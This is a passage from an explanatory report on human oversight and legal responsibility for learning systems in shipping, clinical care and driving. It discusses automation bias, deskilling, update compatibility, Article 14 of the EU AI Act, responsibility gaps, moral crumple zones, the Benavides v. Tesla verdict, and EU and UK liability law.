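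If each ship needs four such interventions, the chance rises to 35 percent. The real figure could be higher, because ships in the same region meet the same fog and storms. A shore centre can reduce the risk by letting operators share ships, but the second operator then starts without knowing the ship's situation.

Researchers who ran simulator exercises for MUNIN reported that operators had trouble staying aware of each ship's situation from a control room. An officer on the bridge feels the ship roll and hears the engine, while the operator has only screens. Published takeover times and error rates for people in charge of several ships appear to be rare, and none are as well established as the figures for drivers. Owners therefore rely mostly on judgement when deciding how many ships to assign to each operator.

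The connection can also fail. Albrecht and colleagues point out that ships have little bandwidth at sea and that radio hardly works under water. An operator who sees a compressed image every few seconds may approve a manoeuvre without being able to assess it. According to IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, a crewless ship is likely to depend on its own software, communications, the remote operations centre and qualified staff at the same time, so testing each separately can miss faults in how they work together.

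### Clinicians and wrong advice

Automation bias can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or to miss something the software didn't flag. Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of automation that would help, often after false alarms, "disuse". A sepsis model can cause both. More than half of its alerts on the imaginary ward are wrong, so nurses may start to ignore them, while a doctor in a hurry may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well.

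Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

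Language models add fluent arguments to their suggestions. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists accepted many of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether training helps. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained for 20 hours in using AI, six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for those who got correct advice.

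The difference is an average over all six cases. If the three cases with correct advice were unaffected, the loss in the other three was about twice as large, or 23 points. The study is a small preprint that used written cases, and real models would hopefully be wrong less than half the time. But frequent errors should also have made the doctors more suspicious. The result shows that doctors with 20 hours of training were still misled by the model's errors. It doesn't show that they would have done better without the model, because the control group got correct advice rather than none.

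### Loss of skill

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues is the most discussed medical test of Bainbridge's claim about fading skills. It covered four centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before and 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

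Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the study's design does not rule out others. The researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, so the patients or working conditions may also have changed. Critics noted that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left the doctors tired or rushed.

Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4 percent, even though such software raises the detection rate in most trials. Either the doctors had got worse so quickly that the software couldn't make up for it, or something else lowered the rate in both groups.

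The doctors also kept practising, since they did 47 percent of the later examinations without the software. Three months seems too short for a skill to fade from disuse under these conditions. A change of habit is more plausible. For example, doctors may have searched the screen less actively because they were used to seeing a marker. A habit is probably easier to reverse than a lost skill. A trial that gave the software to a random selection of doctors, then tested all the doctors without it, could show whether the software caused the drop.

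### When an update makes the user's trust outdated

Users of a good system learn when to distrust it, but that knowledge can become wrong if the system changes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed that an update can therefore make the person and the model together less accurate, even when it makes the model itself more accurate.

Suppose a program reads 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 800 are ordinary, 100 come from a portable machine and 100 show a pacemaker. The doctor has learned that the program is bad at images from portable machines, so she reads those herself and gets 85 percent right. She accepts the program's answer on the other 900.

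| Correct readings | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Program on 800 ordinary images | 760 | 768 |
| Program on 100 portable images | 40 | 95 |
| Program on 100 pacemaker images | 95 | 60 |
| Program alone, all 1,000 | 895 | 923 |
| Doctor and program, with her old habits | 940 | 913 |
| Doctor and program, after she has relearned | not applicable | 948 |

The update corrects more errors than it introduces, but the doctor already caught most of the old ones and doesn't expect the new ones. She and the program together get 27 more images wrong, until she learns to accept its reading of portable images and to check those with pacemakers. If she sees ten pacemaker images a month, she may need several months to notice the pattern. With a new version every three months, she might never catch up. A program that kept learning during use would be even harder to keep up with, because the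 pattern of errors could shift before anyone had described it.

Bansal and colleagues asked online workers to decide whether items from an imaginary factory were defective. The workers got advice from a simulated AI system and learned from experience when it tended to be wrong. When the researchers replaced the system with a more accurate version that made different mistakes, the workers' results got worse.

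They also proposed a measure of compatibility, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version gets right}}$$

For Fibresolve, the lung program, the counts in the previous comparison imply that version 1 was right about 222 patients and version 2 was right about 220 of them, so $C$ is 99.1 percent. That is very high, and doctors would hardly notice the change. But the measure is flawed because it counts ten scattered new errors the same as ten new errors in pacemaker patients, and a user may be able to learn only the second pattern.

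A developer can train for compatibility by adding a penalty $\lambda D$ to the loss, where $D$ is the new model's loss on the cases the old one got right. This resembles the penalty against forgetting, but discourages new errors rather than parameter changes. Bansal and colleagues could often make updates much more compatible with little loss of accuracy on data about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk. Later work suggests that the problem is common. Yan and colleagues (2021) found that image classifiers with similar accuracy still disagree on many images, so a better model gets some images wrong that its predecessor got right.

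Approval procedures mostly miss this effect. The comparison of the two Fibresolve versions, for example, tested each program without a doctor. An update notice helps users only if it describes where the new version is likely to fail. A notice of "improved accuracy" would, if anything, encourage the doctor to trust the program on pacemaker images.

### Whether a person makes the system safer

Some researchers and companies argue that a human supervisor can make things worse. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A supervisor catches 80 of these errors but also wrongly overrules 2 percent of the 9,900 correct decisions, which adds 198 new errors and raises the total from 100 to 218. Supervision reduces total errors only if the supervisor wrongly overrules less than about 0.8 percent of the correct decisions, and this threshold falls as the system improves.

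Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found across 106 experiments that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen results when the AI was better. Goh and colleagues (2024) had 50 doctors diagnose written cases. The median score was 76 percent for doctors who could use GPT-4, 74 percent for those who could not, and 92 percent for GPT-4 alone.

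For some tasks, people are also too slow. The handbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a robot for eye surgery, where it may be safer for the surgeon to review the robot's results over time than to be in the immediate control loop. Driving may be similar. *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, found that Waymo's cars have 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The comparison includes drunk and reckless drivers, so a careful driver would be a tougher standard.

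These findings are a strong argument against adding a person merely to reassure the public, but a weaker one for having nobody at all. Counting errors treats an unnecessary stop and a fatal crash as equal, although a supervisor who causes 198 unnecessary stops and prevents 80 crashes has done well. Waymo's record shows that a car can do without a driver, but because remote staff helped, it doesn't show that a car can do without people altogether. Experiments also usually consist of ordinary cases, while the main reason to keep a person is to handle rare situations missing from the training data.

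Albrecht and colleagues accept full autonomy where the developer can clearly demonstrate safety and no special ethical concern applies. Where such concerns apply, they prefer software that supports a human decision-maker to an autonomous system that a human can veto. They also cite the European Commission's ethics guidelines, which call for more testing and stricter governance when people can exercise less oversight.

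### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU has decided that high-risk systems need human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect when it malfunctions;
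- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Article 26 adds that organisations using the system, such as hospitals, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. On paper, the two articles together cover most of what an intervention needs. They will apply to AI in medical devices from August 2028, but not directly to cars and ships.

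The law's oversight requirements do least to ensure that people have enough time. They set no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many systems one person may oversee, so a hospital could comply formally and still leave a radiologist a few seconds per scan. A market surveillance authority might object that such oversight isn't effective, but it would have to prove that from the law's general wording. The stop button also suits cars and ships better than a sepsis program, whose most dangerous failure is not raising an alert when it should.

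Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, given that the doctors in Pakistan made many errors despite their training. A stronger rule would require the provider to test people and software together, with some wrong outputs mixed in, and to repeat the test after major updates. Article 14 is more demanding for remote biometric identification, where two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no equivalent rule for diagnoses.

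## Who is responsible when a learning system causes harm

People who oversee a system may get the blame when it fails, even if they had no real chance to prevent the harm. There may also be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm because nobody controlled or could foresee what the machine did.

### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from a common view that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.

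Ordinary machines fit this view because the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible because no user could have expected that.

A machine that learns during use changes its own rules after the sale. The maker can then no longer predict its behaviour, and the user has no manual that describes it. Matthias gives four examples:

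- A vehicle on Mars stores images of the ground it has crossed, with a note of how difficult each stretch was. It judges new ground by its resemblance to those images, and falls into a hole.
- A self-adjusting elevator system leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money.
- A program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images finds cancer in a healthy patient.
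- A robot dog discovers that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a child.

Matthias argues that nobody had enough control over these events to deserve blame. He also thinks society can't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't handle tasks like traffic control or medical diagnosis. He concludes that society must find a moral and legal way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

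### What makers can foresee and choose

Matthias is right that most of these makers could not have predicted the particular event, but people are often responsible for a risk without knowing what harm will come of it. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't know whether a child will run into the road, and is still to blame if one does. Likewise, a company that let its robotaxis try smaller and smaller gaps in traffic would know that some merges might end in a crash, even though it could not say which.

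Matthias argues in a footnote that even if 97 percent of elevators run close to their optimum, this doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help settle who is responsible. Requiring a guarantee sets the standard too high. Surgeons can't guarantee that they will make no errors either, and people still judge them by whether the operation was worth the risk.

Makers can also set limits without predicting how a system will behave. A rule that sends an elevator to any floor where someone has waited five minutes would have got the executive to the meeting, whatever the software had learned. A speed limit would have made the robot dog much less dangerous.

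The cancer program is an unusual example because its makers foresaw the errors. They chose to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. That choice may well have been right, and they could explain it to a patient who spent weeks in fear because of a false alarm.

The Mars vehicle fits the argument best, since no simple limit would have kept it out of a hole that looked like safe ground. But harm for which nobody is responsible predates learning machines. Matthias also describes an ordinary remote-controlled vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, and says nobody is responsible for that loss either. Society shares such costs, for example through taxes and insurance.

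The makers also chose to sell machines they couldn't predict. Matthias concedes that an elevator company might be responsible for selling its system without a proper warning, but he doubts that a safer alternative would always exist. He expected useful machines would have to learn while they operate. More than twenty years later, most cars and medical devices with learned software don't learn during use, so a company that sells a continually learning product today has probably rejected a more predictable design.

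Sometimes no single employee knew enough to prevent a harm. For example, one engineer might change how a car predicts other drivers' intentions, another might maintain the feature that keeps the car from blocking buses, and a third might select the tests. Even if all three work carefully, the car may drive past a stopped school bus. The company can still be responsible, because it didn't make anyone check how the parts work together. But a rich company can treat a fine as an ordinary expense. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that anyone who wants to close the responsibility gap has to take on companies such as Google and Apple.

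People can also take on responsibility they would not otherwise have. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), mentions his earlier proposal with Tonkens that a person could accept blame for a robot's acts in advance, and Kiener's view that a person can do so afterwards. In 2015, Volvo promised to accept full liability whenever one of its cars drove itself. Such a promise gives victims someone to sue and the company a reason to be careful. It is less clear that it makes the company blameworthy, since someone can promise to pay for damage they didn't cause.

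### Does the gap exist, and does it matter?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, because he regards responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of machine. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) also deny the gap, arguing that either a harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on the designers, makers or regulators. They argue that the important question is whether the machine's risk is morally acceptable.

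The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps can occur but sees little reason to worry about them. As Champagne quotes him, anyone whose "negligent, reckless or malicious behavior" led to the harm remains blameworthy, however autonomous the machine is. Makers therefore still have reason to be careful, and the gap covers only harms that happen despite proper care.

Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is by definition a problem, just as a calamity by definition bothers somebody. This isn't convincing, because if everyone took proper care and the victim gets compensation, it may be true that nobody is to blame. Champagne's argument also concerns machines with something like free will, and he writes that nobody has built one yet. A robotaxi's behaviour follows from its software and sensor data, and its maker can test that behaviour.

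A more serious objection concerns what "proper care" means. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss Simpson and Müller's comparison with bridges. A bridge can collapse even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts this as long as the risk is as low as technology allows and the danger to each individual is as small as possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet established what reasonable precautions are for AI. Engineers largely agree on how strong a bridge must be, but they have no comparable agreement on how much testing is enough for a sepsis model whose accuracy varies between hospitals. Without that agreement, it is hard to say whether the model's developer was careless.

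### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think that the debate has mixed up several kinds of responsibility. They distinguish four, each of which can be missing:

| Kind of responsibility | What it requires | How AI can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone deserves blame for the harm | Nobody could individually have predicted or prevented a crash |
| Moral accountability | People can explain their decisions to one another | A doctor can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
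| Public accountability | Public bodies can explain their decisions to citizens | An authority relies on a private company's software |
| Active responsibility | People know their duties and are able and willing to fulfil them | Engineers or managers look only at the technical benefits |

Matthias wrote about the culpability gap. The other gaps can occur even when a system does not learn, often for legal or commercial reasons. For example, when NHTSA examined whether Waymo's school-bus correction had worked, the total number of incidents stayed confidential, so outsiders could not judge for themselves.

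A remedy for one gap may do nothing for the others. An insurance payment compensates a patient's family, but they may still not know why the patient was harmed. A faithful explanation of a model's output doesn't make anyone at the hospital responsible for monitoring the model. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore warn against "solutionism", the hope that better explanations or new liability laws will be enough, and recommend designing the whole system of people and machines for meaningful human control.

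They also explain that culpability matters even when victims receive compensation, because the more people can legitimately avoid blame, the less reason they have to aim for a high level of safety. This seems right for individuals, though a company that must pay for every injury still has a strong reason to prevent them.

### Does the argument apply to versioned learning?

Matthias's argument is strongest for continual learning in use, because nobody can test a setting that doesn't exist yet. If the imaginary heart monitor on a ward of feverish patients raises its own alarm limit to 128, no engineer will have seen that limit before. With versioned learning, the maker decides whether to release each version. A company that releases one every eight weeks makes six or seven such decisions a year and can answer for each.

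Perhaps nobody deserves much blame for the first Waymo car that drove past a stopped school bus after the faulty release of 2025, because a careful maker can still miss a fault. The later cases are harder to excuse. Waymo found the cause weeks before the correction reached the last cars, so whoever decided to keep the cars on streets with school buses in the meantime knew about the fault.

What a developer should foresee also changes as research progresses. In 2010, a developer had a fair excuse for retraining a hospital model on records that its own alerts had altered. Researchers have since published simulations of such feedback loops, so the same mistake now looks more like negligence.

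A gap in responsibility is more plausible where products from several companies interact. In CERRE's imaginary hospital, an update to the program that rates patients before surgery makes another company's monitoring program less reliable, although each maker may have tested its own product properly. The hospital chose to combine the programs, but it may not have known about the update or been able to test the combination. Contracts that require makers to announce updates would at least clarify who should have acted.

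### The moral crumple zone

A gap in responsibility leaves too little blame, but the person closest to the harm can also get too much. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open, and the control room had no instrument that directly showed the level of the cooling water. Operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error.

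In 2009, an Air France flight crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. News reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this plane.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that its operators could notice the fault only when patients reported pain. The accidents became public only about two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely reported accidents.

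The death in Tempe in 2018 was that kind of accident, and television stations repeatedly showed a video of the operator looking down. The local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and in 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser crime, in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with relatives of the victim within weeks of the crash, so no jury decided how much of the fault was the company's.

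Elish's concept fits this case only partly. The operator deserved some of the blame, because she would probably have had time to stop if she had been paying attention. But it seems unfair that she was the only person prosecuted. Uber had made the decisions about the braking software and had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, and the NTSB criticised how the company assessed risks and supervised its operators.

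### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided the blame in a case with a similarly distracted driver. In April 2019, he was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

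In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages.

The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three features: a block on using Autopilot in places like this one, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They didn't have to explain why the software acted as it did. The jury held Tesla responsible for how it had dealt with the foreseeable risk that some drivers would stop paying attention, even though it couldn't have predicted this driver's dropped phone.

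Business groups defend Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the driver overrode the safety features by pressing the accelerator. They also warn that a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake for nothing and cause a crash behind it. This trade-off is real, and Uber's engineers faced it too. But the trade-off is a weaker defence against the complaint about driver monitoring, because a camera that checks the driver's eyes doesn't make the car brake.

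The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia support the company. The states want the court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

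### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has rewritten its product liability law with software in mind. The new directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to turn it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Both directives impose strict liability, so an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

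Software counts as a product under the new directive, whether it comes inside a car or on its own. When a court assesses whether a product was safe enough, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after the sale. A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The maker loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control.

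In Matthias's examples, the directive would close only part of the responsibility gap. The child injured by the robot dog could claim against its maker, who couldn't use the defence that the dog had taught itself to gallop. The patient with the false diagnosis could claim for psychological harm if a doctor recognised it as a medical condition. The executive would get nothing, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. The owner of the Mars vehicle would get nothing either, because it doesn't cover property used only for work.

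The directive contains little about users of AI, such as hospitals. The European Commission proposed separate rules to help victims prove that a user or developer was at fault, but withdrew them in 2025.

### One injury under two laws

Suppose a company sells a car with driver assistance in 2027. In June 2028 it retrains the steering network and sends the new version to all customers. In September the car suddenly steers out of its lane and hits a cyclist while the driver is adjusting the radio. The records contain the software version and the steering command, but nobody can explain why the network gave that command. The cyclist's losses total 1 million euros or dollars.

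| | EU, under the new directive | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a defect | The court presumes it after an obvious malfunction, or if proof is excessively difficult and a defect is likely | The cyclist has to prove it |
| Date that counts | When the product left the maker's control, so the update of 2028 counts | The time of manufacture |
| Access to test records | The court can order the maker to hand them over, and presumes a defect if it refuses | Through ordinary pre-trial disclosure, which is broad |
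| If the jury or judge puts 60 percent of the fault on the driver | The maker owes 1 million and can try to recover part of it from the driver | The maker owes 400,000 |
| Punitive damages | The directive provides none | Possible |

In the EU, the cyclist would probably win without knowing why the network steered to the right. The maker might argue that leaving the lane is a known limit of driver assistance rather than a malfunction. The cyclist's expert could then run the old and new versions on the recorded sensor data. If the old version stays in its lane, the new one is likely defective, and the court should presume that it is. The maker could still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available then, but that would be difficult if a simple comparison reveals it. Member states may also exclude this defence.

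The cyclist could also win in Florida. According to the Chamber's brief, courts there ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Few consumers expect a car to swerve at a cyclist, and the old software is an obvious alternative design.

The date of manufacture is a bigger problem. Florida law judges a product by the state of the art at the time of manufacture. This works well for a steering column, but a car built in 2027 with software from 2028 has at least two dates. If a court chose 2027, the maker could argue that nobody knew then how to test for this fault. If the court treated the update as a separate product, the maker would have to meet the standards of 2028.

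### Insurers pay first in Britain

Under a 2018 British law, if an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the victim doesn't have to settle that dispute. The insurer has lawyers and engineers to pursue such a claim, which an injured cyclist usually does not have. Insurers may refuse to cover a policyholder's own injuries if the policyholder knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update, but they still have to pay other victims.

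The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every self-driving car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally its maker, which is responsible for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the car's driving while the system is in control, but must take over when the system issues a valid request. If the company fails in its duties, the authorities can fine it or suspend its authorisation. Managers can face criminal charges if the company hides safety information.

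This arrangement makes a moral crumple zone much less likely. But it covers only cars the government has authorised as self-driving, so a driver using a feature like Autopilot remains responsible. In 2025 most of the Act was not in force, and the government said it aimed to complete the regulatory system in the second half of 2027.

### The ship's master

Every ship under the IMO's voluntary code for autonomous ships has a master with overall responsibility, even if the master works on shore and the ship has no crew. This makes it clear who is in charge, but a master on shore relies mainly on the ship's sensors and software for information, and could be blamed for a failure that these systems did not report.

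Ships' masters have gone to prison for accidents they had little control over. In 2007 a drifting crane barge hit the tanker *Hebei Spirit*, which was anchored off South Korea, and caused a huge oil spill. A court sentenced the tanker's master and chief officer to prison, but the country's supreme court overturned the sentences in 2009.

Shipowners and their insurers normally pay for the damage their ships cause. Under a 1910 convention that many shipping nations follow, though not the United States, liability for a collision between ships depends on fault. If the cause remains in doubt, each side bears its own losses. If a crewless ship turns too late and sinks a fishing boat, radar tracks may show that it broke the collision regulations, and a court might accept this as fault without knowing why the software delayed the turn. But if the situation was ambiguous and the ship kept no camera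 images or record of how its software classified the boat, the fisherman may get nothing from the shipowner. If he was injured, he could still try to sue the software maker under product liability law.

### The clinician

Courts generally judge doctors by whether they gave the care that a competent colleague would have given. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) applied this standard to AI advice in the United States. A doctor who gives the usual treatment is fairly safe from liability, even after rejecting advice that turns out to be right. A doctor who follows the software and departs from the usual treatment risks liability if the patient comes to harm. This encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway.

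Juries may be less forgiving when a doctor overrules the software. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to judge a fictional lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About half sided with the patient when the software had also missed the bleed, compared with about 73 percent when the software had flagged it.

On the imaginary sepsis ward, 62 of 113 alerts are false. Doctors have to reject many of them and will sooner or later reject a real one. The log then contains a warning that the doctor rejected, but it may not record that dozens of similar warnings were false. Prescribing unnecessary antibiotics carries much less legal risk, so fear of lawsuits could strengthen automation bias. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI so far, and it is uncertain how they will treat such logs.

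Hospitals can also be liable if they choose a poor system or don't monitor it, and their contracts often limit what they can recover from the maker. In the EU, these contracts can't limit what the maker owes an injured patient under the directive. The company behind IDx-DR has said that it accepts liability for its system's errors. That makes sense for a program whose result no clinician interprets, because only the maker can correct it.
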